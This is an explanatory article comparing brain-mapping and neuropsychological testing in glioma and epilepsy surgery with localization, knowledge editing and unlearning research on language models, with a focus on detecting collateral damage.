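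Surgeons still disagree about negative mapping. Al-Adli and colleagues, who also work at UCSF, call its false-negative rate exceedingly low. *Combination of Multimodal MRI, Neuronavigation, and Awake Craniotomy in Removing Tumors* describes finding at least one speech site as the accepted standard, and treats the effect of negative mapping on lasting deficits as an open question. As a partial substitute for the missing control, Al-Adli and colleagues describe sliding a strip of electrodes under the brain's outer membrane, beyond the edge of the opening, to find a site for movement or sensation. A response there confirms that the equipment and current are working in this patient, but not that the language task was the right one.

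The opposite error, sparing tissue that the patient could have done without, is harder to measure. Surgeons leave positive sites alone, so they rarely find out whether removing them would have caused harm. *A Data-Based Approach for Selecting Pre- and Intra-Operative Language Mapping Tasks* (Ekert, Kirkman and colleagues, 2021) lists several causes of these false positives. The current can travel along nerve fibres and disrupt a distant region, the patient may be tired, or the task may be the wrong difficulty.

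### How a map misses working tissue

Stimulation can identify a site as positive only for the task the patient is doing at that moment. Ekert and colleagues describe an earlier study of temporal lobe epilepsy in which sparing the sites for naming pictures did not reliably protect patients' language. Some patients also had sites where stimulation blocked naming in response to something they heard. Language declined in six of the seven patients who had such sites removed, compared with three of the twelve who kept them. The numbers are small, but they are a rare record of what happens when surgeons remove sites that a different task would have marked as positive. Sanai and colleagues mapped everyone in English, including 18 patients for whom it was a second language, so they did not test those patients' first language.

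Even with a suitable task, the current may be too weak to have an effect, or the effect may be too slight for anyone to notice. A patient who hesitates before giving the right name has not failed the task under the usual rule.

Testing one site at a time can also miss areas that matter, because neighbouring areas may be able to compensate for each other. Gonen, Gazit and colleagues (2017), in *Intra-operative multi-site stimulation*, examined this in 15 patients in Tel Aviv. After mapping each patient in the ordinary way, they stimulated two sites at once, neither of which had shown an effect on its own. This disrupted language in 11 of the 15. Ordinary mapping had found nothing in three patients, and in two of those three the paired stimulation caused word-finding trouble or hesitation. These effects may occur simply because two currents disturb more tissue than one. The surgeons spared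 the sites they found this way, so nobody knows whether removing them would have caused a lasting deficit.

Surgeons can also miss function in deep fibres. According to Chen and colleagues, most long-term deficits arise during the deep part of the removal. In 702 UCSF operations near the movement areas, the older stimulation technique located the descending movement fibres in only 43% of cases, which is one reason the hospital changed its method. For language, *Beyond the cortex, early deficits, late recovery* (Nassor, Mousazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of awake surgery with 532 patients. Deficit rates at three months or later ranged from 0 to 47%. The highest rate came from a test of naming famous faces, in patients who had lost part of one fibre tract. Across whole groups of patients with standardised testing, the range was 0 to 5.6%.

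Chen and colleagues say that UCSF does not routinely map working memory, planning or spatial thinking during surgery, although other teams have tried. Al-Adli and colleagues say progress is slow because such tests are complicated and take time, and an awake patient tires. But they describe encouraging results from one group, which stimulated deep fibres while patients did a simplified Stroop task, a test of suppressing an automatic response. When surgeons spared the sites where stimulation disrupted the task, patients had few deficits three months later, and the surgeons removed no less tumour.

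Studies also find more deficits after surgery when they count more kinds of problems. *Glioma surgery with intraoperative mapping*, a Danish study, included mild deficits, problems with thinking and problems that patients reported themselves. At 12 months, 18% of patients had new or worse deficits of minor or moderate severity. Only 10% had no deficit, compared with 39% before the operation. The study attributes its high rates to this broader definition of a deficit, and still supports mapping.

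### Regions called non-eloquent

Surgeons often call tissue non-eloquent if it lies outside the areas for movement, sensation, vision and language, and some argue for removing more of it to get beyond the tumour's edge. Chohan, Flores and colleagues questioned this in *“Non-Eloquent” brain regions predict neuropsychological outcome in tumor patients undergoing awake craniotomy* (2024), using data from the University of New Mexico Hospital. They had complete results for 42 patients who took a broad set of cognitive tests before awake surgery and again four to six months later.

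The patients' combined score fell by 0.20 standard deviations. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.09 for this decline, but the results section gives 0.009, which fits the reported test statistic of 2.75, so the decline was statistically significant. Language fell most, by 0.36, followed by executive functioning (0.26) and attention (0.24). Memory hardly changed. All the patients had undergone awake surgery, in which surgeons take the most care to protect language.

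Chohan and colleagues then measured the volume of 66 regions of cortex on preoperative scans, and looked for regions whose volume predicted each patient's change in score. Four regions together accounted for 76% of the variation. One was the right lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eye socket that surgeons have traditionally considered non-eloquent. It was the only region in the statistical model for the 17 patients with tumours on the right side. Chohan and colleagues suggest it acts as a reserve that helps patients cope with the loss of tissue elsewhere.

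The finding is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The predictor was how much of a region the patient had before surgery, not how much the surgeon removed, so the study cannot show that removing orbitofrontal cortex causes a decline. Two of the four regions belong to the strip for movement and sensation, which surgeons already treat as eloquent. Picking the best four of 66 candidates in only 42 patients can also produce a close fit partly by luck, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Radiation after the operation may also have lowered the scores of the 32 patients who had it. The evidence is firmer that these patients lost some ability in attention and executive functioning, which a map built from movement and speech tasks does not cover.

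### Whether patients do better with mapping

None of this shows how patients would have fared without a map. *Impact of Intraoperative Stimulation Brain Mapping on Glioma Surgery Outcome* (De Witt Hamer et al., 2012) addressed that question by pooling earlier studies. According to Al-Adli and colleagues' summary, surgeons who used stimulation removed more tumour and caused fewer severe late deficits, even though their patients' tumours were more often in functional regions. These harder cases should have made mapping look worse, which strengthens the result. But the comparison was not randomised. Hospitals that offer mapping may also have more experienced surgeons, and patients who can cooperate while awake may be healthier from the start.

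Later studies tried to reduce this problem by matching patients. *Advancements in Imaging and Neurosurgical Techniques for Brain Tumor Resection* describes one that compared 134 patients who were awake during surgery with 402 similar patients who were asleep. Six months later, 26% of the awake group had neurological deficits, compared with 41% of the other group. But surgeons or hospital boards had chosen the type of operation, and matching can only balance factors that the doctors recorded.

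Nowacka, Śniegocki and colleagues (2026), in *Awake Craniotomy Versus General Anesthesia for Resection of High-Grade Gliomas*, searched for all studies comparing the two approaches in faster-growing gliomas and found eleven, only one of them randomised. Only two studies, neither randomised, tracked deficits at three months, and the rates were 13% with awake mapping and 21% under general anaesthesia. The randomised trial was small, and its survival result favoured general anaesthesia, while the pooled result favoured awake surgery.

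A larger randomised comparison, *The SAFE-Trial*, is under way. It will assign 246 patients with suspected glioblastoma, the most aggressive glioma, to awake surgery or surgery under general anaesthesia. BiotechHunter's page on the trial lists a completion date of September 2027. According to Al-Adli and colleagues, the main outcomes are the amount of tumour removed and the score on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale. That scale is a short bedside examination for stroke patients, so the main results could miss a narrow loss of memory or word-finding.

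## Whether a model can be mapped before it is changed

Mapping a brain before cutting it makes sense if an ability depends on identifiable parts, disturbing the brain can reveal those parts, and sparing them protects the ability. If the same were true of language models, a developer could find the weights behind a model's knowledge of ordinary virology, hold them fixed while removing the hazardous material, and worry much less about testing afterwards. Researchers have now tested all three premises on models. Some skills depend on a few identifiable parts, but the evidence for the other two premises is weaker.

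### Skills that depend on a few attention heads

Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a large model can have thousands of them. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, turned off heads in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion weights by setting the heads' output to zero. They tested mathematics, coding, rhyming and swearing. Turning off as few as five heads lowered scores on the targeted skill by up to 60% and left scores on unrelated benchmarks largely unchanged.

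Turning off every head in turn would take thousands of test runs. Bair and colleagues turned off random groups of heads and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed, which took up to 50 times fewer runs. The regression assumes that the losses from turning off individual heads add together, so it could miss two heads that compensate for each other. Surgeons in Tel Aviv may have encountered similar compensation in the brain when stimulating two sites together disrupted speech, though stimulating either one alone did not.

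A developer still could not preserve a model's mathematical skill by protecting the five mathematics heads. When Bair and colleagues kept a skill's own heads and turned off most of the others, the model did badly at that skill too. They also found universal heads, which many skills depend on. Their definition of a skill excludes pure factual recall, which many removals target.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

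For facts, the usual way to look for a location is causal tracing, the first step of ROME: add noise to the subject's name, restore one saved activation or a few from adjacent layers, and see whether the answer returns. With $p_{\text{clean}}$ for the probability of the right answer without noise, $p_{\text{corrupted}}$ for its probability with noise, and $p_{\text{restored}}$ for its probability after the restoration, the size of the effect is

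$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A restoration that raised it to 0.46 would have an effect of about one half.

Meng and colleagues found two sites in GPT-2 XL. One is at the end of the subject's name, and the other is at the end of the prompt in the final layers, where attention matters more than the feed-forward modules. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same method and reports the same two sites in all four models it covers.

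Tracing differs from electrical stimulation in what it tests. A surgeon disrupts one spot in a working brain to test whether the patient needs it. In tracing, the researcher starts with a disrupted run of the model and repairs one spot to see whether that is enough to bring the answer back. A model could have several spots that are each enough, and so not need any particular one.

The layer to which a fact is traced also depends on the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with one prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. The Space Needle's link to Seattle moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These are a few hand-picked prompts, but they show how a developer who wants to edit a single layer could end up choosing a different one for each phrasing.

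### Edits that work in the wrong place

In 2023 Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing helps in choosing where to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers, restarting from the original model for every edit. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

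Tracing effects were little help in predicting whether an edit would succeed, although they should help if a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

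Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for any map to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other scores, including one for how well the edit preserved neighbouring facts, and with a method that sets activations to zero. They also tried erasing facts, which is closer to capability removal. Across every kind of edit and editing method they tried, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

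Their explanation is that each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing may correctly show where information about a fact passes through the model, but that may not be the best place to change the fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) makes the related suggestion that edits exploit the attention mechanism that retrieves a fact and leave the stored fact unchanged.

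Most later work has supported the 2023 result. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in which well-chosen edits to random attention heads worked just as well as edits to the heads that a standard method had linked to truthfulness. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) is more favorable to localization. It hypothesizes that edits last better when they target the layers that look up a fact rather than the places that tracing picks out. The hypothesis is about whether a removed fact can come back, but a removal that lasts can still cause collateral damage.

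### Planting knowledge in known weights

In all of these studies, nobody knew where the models actually stored the facts. Comparing the results with a second localization method would show only whether the two methods agree, not whether either is correct. Some researchers have therefore put the knowledge in a place they chose.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught models facts about invented writers by changing only a random 10% of the vectors in each model's feed-forward modules. They then made the models unlearn the facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Targeting the true location made no detectable difference to the balance between forgetting and retention across four unlearning methods and two models (p > 0.3 in every comparison). Each comparison used only five random seeds, so a small benefit could have gone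 unnoticed.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *LACUNA* and reached a more favourable view of localization. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change them all. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorised too little to be useful.

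The team used three of the groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set. They ran several unlearning methods and measured how well the resulting changes identified the weights that held the forget set. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from inside the planted region scores higher than one from outside it. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. For comparison, they built an oracle that was given the true region and changed only the weights inside it.

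The existing methods were AlphaEdit, which edits a few layers and is designed to preserve other facts; MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which modules to change; and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that omits the comparison to the original model. The table gives the 7-billion-weight model's results across four kinds of personal data, such as email addresses and birth cities.

| Method | Localization AUC | Forget-set answers still correct (share of tokens) | Probability of retain-set answers | Change in MMLU score (points) |
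|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.50 | 14 to 47% | 0.2 to 1.7% | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.50 | 0.1 to 10% | 0 to 25% | −1.5 to +0.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.6 to 10% | 100% | −31 to −25 |
| Oracle | 0.91 | 0 to 11% | over 99% | −1.5 to +0.7 |

None of the existing methods did much better than chance at finding the right weights. SimNPO removed the target and preserved the retain set perfectly, but the larger model lost 25 to 31 points on MMLU, a broad exam, while the smaller model lost less than 3. MemFlex preserved the MMLU score but greatly lowered the probability of the answers about retained people. Only the oracle did well on every measure.

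Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise localization makes unlearning much easier, but their comparison does not fully support this because the oracle also used a different loss from the other methods. When Lee and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed only the region, the advantage disappeared. MemFlex also shows that a method can miss the planted weights altogether and still leave MMLU scores almost unchanged. Ordinary training does not confine a person's data to 5% of the weights, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that knowledge may not always have a clear location.

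In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested finding a fact separately from removing it. They planted invented facts in known parts of a model and located them almost perfectly (AUC 0.981). Yet the place where a fact was stored was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would give. Training small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, was better for 35 of the 36.

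They then ranked parts of the model by what the planned update would do there. For each part $g$, gradients give a first estimate of how far a small step would advance the forgetting ($e_F$), damage the retain set ($e_R$), damage other behaviour the developer wants to protect ($e_P$), and shift neutral text ($e_N$). The score is

$$s(g) = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R,\, e_P,\, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A part scores well if changing it helps the forgetting and does little else. Models unlearned with the help of this score, and a later check on whether to revise the choice, did better on average in 19 of 20 comparisons with other ways of choosing parts, although several margins were close to zero. The score can count damage only to behaviour for which the developer has supplied examples.

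### Sparing the parts that matter

AlphaEdit is a direct attempt to protect what a model should keep. It starts from the keys of a sample of facts to preserve, the vectors that the feed-forward module uses to look them up. If the columns of $K_0$ are those keys, the method allows only changes $\Delta$ to the weight matrix $W$ for which

$$\Delta K_0 = 0, \quad\text{so that}\quad (W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0$$

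The module's output for the sampled facts then stays exactly the same, however large the change. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original tests with 2,000 edits per model. The score on facts about closely related subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0% in Llama 3 8B and from 83.4% to 75.7% in GPT-J. Neither model's score fell on a different benchmark, which follows each edit with an unrelated question.

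The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, so neighbouring facts outside the sample are not protected. Suresh and Hariharan add that it also depends on the editing method having found the right key. Beyond about 5,000 edits, the protection weakened, and edited models did worse on general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests. That many edits is a severe test, and one or two would do far less harm.

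If a model uses the same weights for the capability being removed and for something worth keeping, there are no separate weights to leave alone. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested how much this matters by training six small models on the same Wikipedia text. The models differed in the share of training, from none to all, during which biology articles could change only a small reserved set of weights. The larger that share, the more a model's activations for biology differed from those for other subjects.

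The team then unlearned biology from each model with three methods. At the same level of forgetting, the models that kept biology most separate lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects under two of the methods, one of them RMU. Under the third, the difference was only a factor of 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. Performance fell most in medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and were not in the retain set.

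These models had only 254 million weights, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the overlap. The special training also has to happen while the model is learning, so a developer who measures overlap in a finished model cannot easily undo it.

### Forecasting damage from the texts

A developer can also try to predict the damage without looking for a location. *PreUnlearn*, in which Su and colleagues measured perplexity at different distances from the forget set, was mainly an attempt to do this. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 subject clusters and drew 10 forget sets of 50 texts from each cluster. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions.

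After each run, they divided the new perplexity by the old one for the forget set, other text on the same subject, and text on the other subjects. For the gradient ascent runs on Llama, they also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages.

| Text | Perplexity after ÷ before | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
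| Same subject | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Damage decreased with distance from the forget set but still reached other subjects. This pattern held for both models and all three algorithms, though the amounts differed greatly. On the forget set, gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity by only 1.05 to 1.65 in either model. The quiz gives weaker evidence of a steady decline with distance. It covers one model and one algorithm, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount on the same subject as on other subjects.

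To compare runs of different strength, Su and colleagues define a collateral damage ratio. For a forget set $f$ and some other text $e$,

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

A value near 0 means the other text was hardly affected, 1 means it was affected as much as the target, and a higher value means it was affected more. The averages in the table give about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects. The ratio measures selectivity but not the size of the damage. If perplexity rose by 5% on the target and just under 3% elsewhere, the ratio would also be 0.54, though hardly anyone using the model would notice the damage.

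They then trained three standard statistical models to predict this ratio before any unlearning. The inputs were 80 measurements of the two sets of text, such as length, vocabulary and variety. Some came from embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model computes so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The strongest predictor by far was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. Damage tended to be lower when the sets were farther apart, and higher when the forget set contained long texts that resembled one another.

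Su and colleagues tested the predictions on subjects left out of training. They repeatedly trained on eight of nine subjects and predicted results for forget sets from the one left out, then kept the tenth for a final test. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that a predictor explains.

| Model and algorithm | Best predictor across nine subjects | The same predictor on the tenth | Best of the three on the tenth |
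|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The last column somewhat overstates how well the method works, because an auditor has to choose a predictor before seeing the new subject. In the column before it, which is a fairer guide, the forecasts explain about half the variation for gradient ascent and NPO, and more than 80% for UNDIAL.

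Su and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to rank subjects by risk, but how well the forecasts do this is less clear. They report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models in one place, but 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama in another, apparently from the same kind of test.

The study has other limits, most of which Su and colleagues acknowledge. All the text came from Wikipedia, and perplexity was the main outcome, so the forecasts provide little information about reasoning, refusals or factual consistency. The researchers did not test RMU or vary the training settings. Each predictor also applies to only one model and one algorithm, and was trained on the results of 90 unlearning runs. Doing that many runs is reasonable for a company that handles many deletion requests, but not for one that wants to remove a single body of hazardous knowledge.

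### What a map is good for

A developer needs a map less than a surgeon does, because the developer can run the removal on a copy of the model, test it, and throw the copy away. A forecast is useful when there are too many possible removals to try, or too many abilities to test thoroughly. It can help the developer choose between forget sets or decide which subjects to add to the retain set. It can also show an auditor where to test most thoroughly. For most removals that will be the neighbouring knowledge, where Su and colleagues and Wybitul and colleagues found more damage than in distant subjects.

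A test is worth running even when the forecast predicts little damage. The 7-billion-weight model in *LACUNA* lost at least 25 points on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, after SimNPO removed invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. Those subjects have little to do with such details, so a forecast based on the distance between texts would probably have ranked them near the bottom for expected damage.

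## How surgical test batteries find narrow deficits

Mapping during an operation helps a surgeon avoid damage, but it does not show what the patient lost. To find that out, many hospitals give patients a test battery before and after surgery. A test battery is a fixed set of tests, each scoring a different ability. Hospitals mainly compare the results with the patient's own earlier scores, because someone who was very good with words can lose a good deal of that ability and still score above average.

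### What a battery contains

A full battery covers several domains of ability. The tests in this table are all well established.

| Domain | Example | What the patient does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Boston Naming Test | Names 60 line drawings, which get harder |
| Verbal memory | Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test | Hears 15 unrelated words five times, then recalls them after each hearing and again half an hour later |
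| Attention | Digit span | Repeats longer and longer strings of digits |
| Executive function | Trail Making Test, part B | Switches between numbers and letters: 1, A, 2, B |
| Visuospatial skill | Line bisection | Marks the middle of a line |
| Social cognition | Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test | Judges what people feel from photographs of their eyes |

Hospitals have not agreed on a standard set of tests. Amores-Carrera and Martín-Monzón (2025), in *Neuropsychological outcomes following awake surgery in adult glioma patients*, reviewed 34 studies and found that differences in the tests and their timing made the results hard to compare. Several of the studies covered only language. Testing during surgery also focuses on language. De Zwart and Ruis (2024), in *An update on tests used for intraoperative monitoring of cognition*, reviewed 272 studies and found that 90.4% included language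 tests. Language was the only domain tested in 40%, down from 68% in a review of earlier work. De Zwart and Ruis still see a need for tests of memory and executive function that patients can do on the operating table.

Psychologists add tests for the part of the brain at risk. *Presurgical Language Mapping* describes a patient with a tumour low in the temporal lobe who named objects as well as healthy people do, but was slightly worse at naming actions. Before surgery, the team mapped both abilities with magnetic pulses through the skull. Object naming depended mostly on sites in the parietal lobe, while action naming also depended on sites in the temporal lobe, where the surgeons planned to enter. Electrical stimulation during the operation confirmed the temporal sites, and the surgeons avoided them.

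The choice of tests also depends on the patient's work and languages. De Zwart and Ruis list operations in which patients played the guitar, knitted or assembled car parts. Trouble with planning or multitasking may go unnoticed in hospital and become serious only when the patient returns to work. One team tested a patient's sign language by mixing real signs with invented ones and asking which were real. In a group of 84 patients included in Nassor and colleagues' review, surgeons mapped each patient's native language with an interpreter present to identify errors. For a language model, the equivalent is to test the tasks and languages that its users depend on.

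### Why each ability needs its own score

Psychologists often convert each result to a z-score,

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the patient's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for comparable healthy people. *Differential Effects of Awake Glioma Surgery in “Critical” Language Areas on Cognition* follows a patient with a tumour near Broca's area. Between the test before surgery and the one three months after it, the patient's word recall rose from −1.60 to −0.50 and the Trail Making score from −2.40 to 0.30. Suppose the same patient had also lost two standard deviations in naming. The average of the three scores would still have risen by 0.6.

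Short screening tests usually report a single total, which can hide a narrow deficit. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) has 30 points, 3 of them for naming. *The clinical and neurocognitive functional changes with awake brain mapping for gliomas* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports MoCA scores for 79 of 80 patients who had awake surgery at a Chinese hospital. The mean score rose from 19.95 before surgery to 26.65 three months later, and the average for naming also rose. Yet 12 of the 80 patients had a deficit that lasted three months, seven in speech or language and five in movement. If all seven patients with speech or language deficits had lost every naming point, the mean total would have fallen by less than 0.3.

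The rise may reflect real recovery, for example because the tumour no longer pressed on the brain. Practice could also have contributed, since patients took the same version of the MoCA before surgery and at three months. The MoCA helps find people who need a fuller examination, but it is too short to replace one.

*Filling the gap* (Ohy, Formentin and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol that falls between a screen and a full battery. It is designed for Portuguese speakers at a hospital in São Paulo and takes 23 minutes on average. Its ten subtests, with five items each, cover naming, verbal memory, semantics (what things are and what they are for), calculation, writing, visual memory, reading, word formation, drawing and spelling. Patients take it in the week before surgery, within 48 hours afterwards and again at 30 days, with slightly different items each time so they cannot rely on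 remembered answers.

The patient has to name two of the pictures while alternately opening and closing the hands, which leaves less attention for finding the word. A correct name that takes longer than 20 seconds is recorded but scores nothing, so patients who have become very slow to find words get lower scores.

Of 50 patients, 36 completed all three rounds. Their total scores did not change significantly. But a patient who scored 46 out of 50 before surgery and could no longer name any of the five pictures afterwards would still score 41, and Ohy and colleagues count 40 or more as good. The subtests were more informative. Before surgery, patients with tumours in the temporal lobe did worst on verbal and visual memory, while those with tumours in the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain, did worst on naming and semantics.

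### Tests that are too easy

When people get nearly everything right on a test, the test is at ceiling and has little power to detect a partial loss. In the São Paulo group, the median score before surgery was already 43 out of 50, and a quarter of the patients scored about 47 or more.

A simple model shows why. Suppose an operation divides a patient's odds of answering any item correctly by $k$. If the chance of a right answer was $p$ before surgery, then afterwards it is

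$$p_{\text{after}} = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

With $k = 3$, a patient's accuracy falls from 98% to 94% on an easy item and from 60% to 33% on a harder one. The same injury thus produces a drop seven times as large on the harder item. Items can also be too hard, since accuracy that starts at 5% falls by only about 3 points.

The Boston Naming Test avoids much of this problem because its 60 drawings get steadily harder. Reindl, Walther and colleagues (2023), in *Age of epilepsy onset as modulating factor for naming deficit*, gave it to 141 patients before and six months after epilepsy surgery on the left side of the brain. They counted 48 or more correct answers as normal and a loss of at least five as a decline, so someone who fell from 58 to 50 had declined but was still in the normal range. Of the 141 patients, 43 (30%) declined, and 27 of those had started with a normal score.

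The easy pictures that the UCSF team uses during stimulation would make a poor before-and-after test, because a patient whose naming had weakened could still name most of them correctly.

Memory tests have the opposite limit. In *Superior Verbal Memory Outcome After Stereotactic Laser Amygdalohippocampotomy*, Drane, Willie and colleagues (2021) warn that some patients' initial scores are too high or too low for a significant change to be possible. One group in their study recalled an average of only 4.8 of the 15 words after half an hour, even before surgery, so many of those patients could not have scored much lower.

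### Naming famous faces

The uncinate fasciculus is a hook-shaped bundle of nerve fibres that connects the front of the temporal lobe with the frontal lobe. *What is the role of the uncinate fasciculus?* (Papagno, Miracapillo and colleagues, 2011) reports on 44 patients who had awake surgery for a glioma in the left frontal or temporal lobe. In 18 of them, the surgeons removed part of the tract along with the tumour. Patients took a battery of tests before surgery, in the first week after it and at three months. Besides the usual tests of fluency, comprehension, repetition and object naming, they had to name famous people from photographs.

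Nassor and colleagues give the numbers who scored below the cut-off on famous faces.

| Time after surgery | Part of the tract removed | Tract spared |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 7 of 18 (39%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Three months | 8 of 17 (47%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

At three months, patients who had lost part of the tract were also worse at naming objects. Their conceptual knowledge was intact, so they seem to have had trouble finding names rather than recognizing people or objects. *Long-term proper name anomia after removal of the uncinate fasciculus* (Riva, 2016) reports on 17 of the patients 9 to 12 months after surgery. Object naming and fluency had returned to their earlier levels, but patients without the tract still had difficulty with proper names. By then, a test that used only pictures of objects would have missed their deficit.

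The 47% is far higher than the rate at UCSF, where clinicians found that 2.4% of patients had a new or worse language deficit at three months. This is partly because the patients and the surgery differed. UCSF reported on everyone who had language mapping, wherever the tumour was, while the 47% applies only to people who lost part of one tract. When surgeons spared that tract, the rate on the same test was 10%. UCSF also counted only deficits that had appeared or worsened since the operation, whereas the 47% is based on scores below a cut-off, which can include people who were already poor at naming faces.

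The choice of test also matters. The UCSF examination included no famous faces, so most of the eight impaired patients might have passed it. Nobody gave both examinations to both groups, so we cannot say exactly how much each cause contributed to the gap. Most likely, removing the tract caused the loss and the face test revealed it. If so, a figure like 47% required both. Formal testing does not always find a deficit. Nassor and colleagues describe one group of 225 patients who took a standard aphasia battery and another of 81 who took a picture-naming test, and neither group had any lasting language deficits.

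With so few patients, the difference between 47% and 10% is uncertain but probably real. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. Six patients with a spared tract had no usable result at three months. If all six had been impaired, the rate in that group would have been 31%, though nothing suggests that they were. A more serious concern is that the tumour may have caused some of the harm, because the surgeons removed the tract when the tumour had grown into it.

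Other evidence on the tract is mixed. *Converting sounds to meaning with ventral semantic language networks* cites a study in which removing the tract caused only brief naming problems, and calls the question controversial. *Networks for proper versus common name retrieval* offers more support, describing a large study, mostly of stroke patients, in which damage to the left uncinate fasciculus predicted difficulty with proper names. Tumour growth cannot explain that result. The paper also mentions two patients who gradually lost the ability to retrieve proper but not common names while surgeons were removing the tract.

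Papagno and colleagues could choose a revealing test because they knew which fibres the surgeons had cut. Developers seldom know in such detail what a removal has damaged, but they can start from the forget set instead.

### Two routes to the same target

Surgeons can treat epilepsy that starts deep in the temporal lobe by destroying the hippocampus and the amygdala beside it. In open surgery, they reach these structures through the outer part of the lobe, removing or cutting healthy tissue on the way, sometimes including the uncinate fasciculus. In laser ablation, they insert a thin optical fibre from the back of the head and heat the target.

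*Better object recognition and naming outcome with MRI-guided stereotactic laser amygdalohippocampotomy* (Drane, Loring and colleagues, 2015) compared 19 patients who had laser surgery with 39 who had open surgery. All took tests of naming objects and of naming and recognising famous people. No laser patient declined on any test, while 32 of the 39 open-surgery patients declined on at least one. Both operations destroy the hippocampus, so its loss could not explain the difference. Drane and colleagues attributed the deficits to the damage open surgery does on the way to the hippocampus.

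The side of the operation determined which test revealed the harm. After open surgery on the side dominant for language, 21 of 22 patients got worse at naming, and after open surgery on the other side, 11 of 17 got worse at recognising famous faces. A naming test alone would have given a misleading picture of those 17. *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing traditional surgical approaches and laser interstitial thermal therapy* (Stavrogianni, Poprelka and colleagues, 2025) includes a study in which 23 of 52 patients improved on the Boston Naming Test after right-sided open surgery and none declined.

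The 2015 comparison was neither randomised nor blinded, and the company that made the laser system paid some of the costs. Only ten of the laser patients had surgery on the language side. None of them declined, but with a group that small, the true rate of decline could still be as high as 26%.

Later data support a smaller advantage. Stavrogianni and colleagues combined the available studies and found that naming declined in 43% of patients after left-sided open surgery and in 9% after laser treatment. Verbal memory declined in 36% after surgery and 29% after laser treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that tested only verbal memory might have concluded that the two treatments were about equally harmful. Laser treatment may control seizures slightly less well, and studies with better seizure control tended to report more naming decline. However, the laser's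 advantage in naming remained after adjustment for seizure control.

The memory result is less certain than the naming result. In the 2021 study by Drane and colleagues, verbal memory declined in 12 of 40 patients after open surgery and in 2 of 40 after laser treatment. But most of the patients had chosen their own operation, and the pooled estimate for laser treatment is very imprecise, ranging from 9% to 62%.

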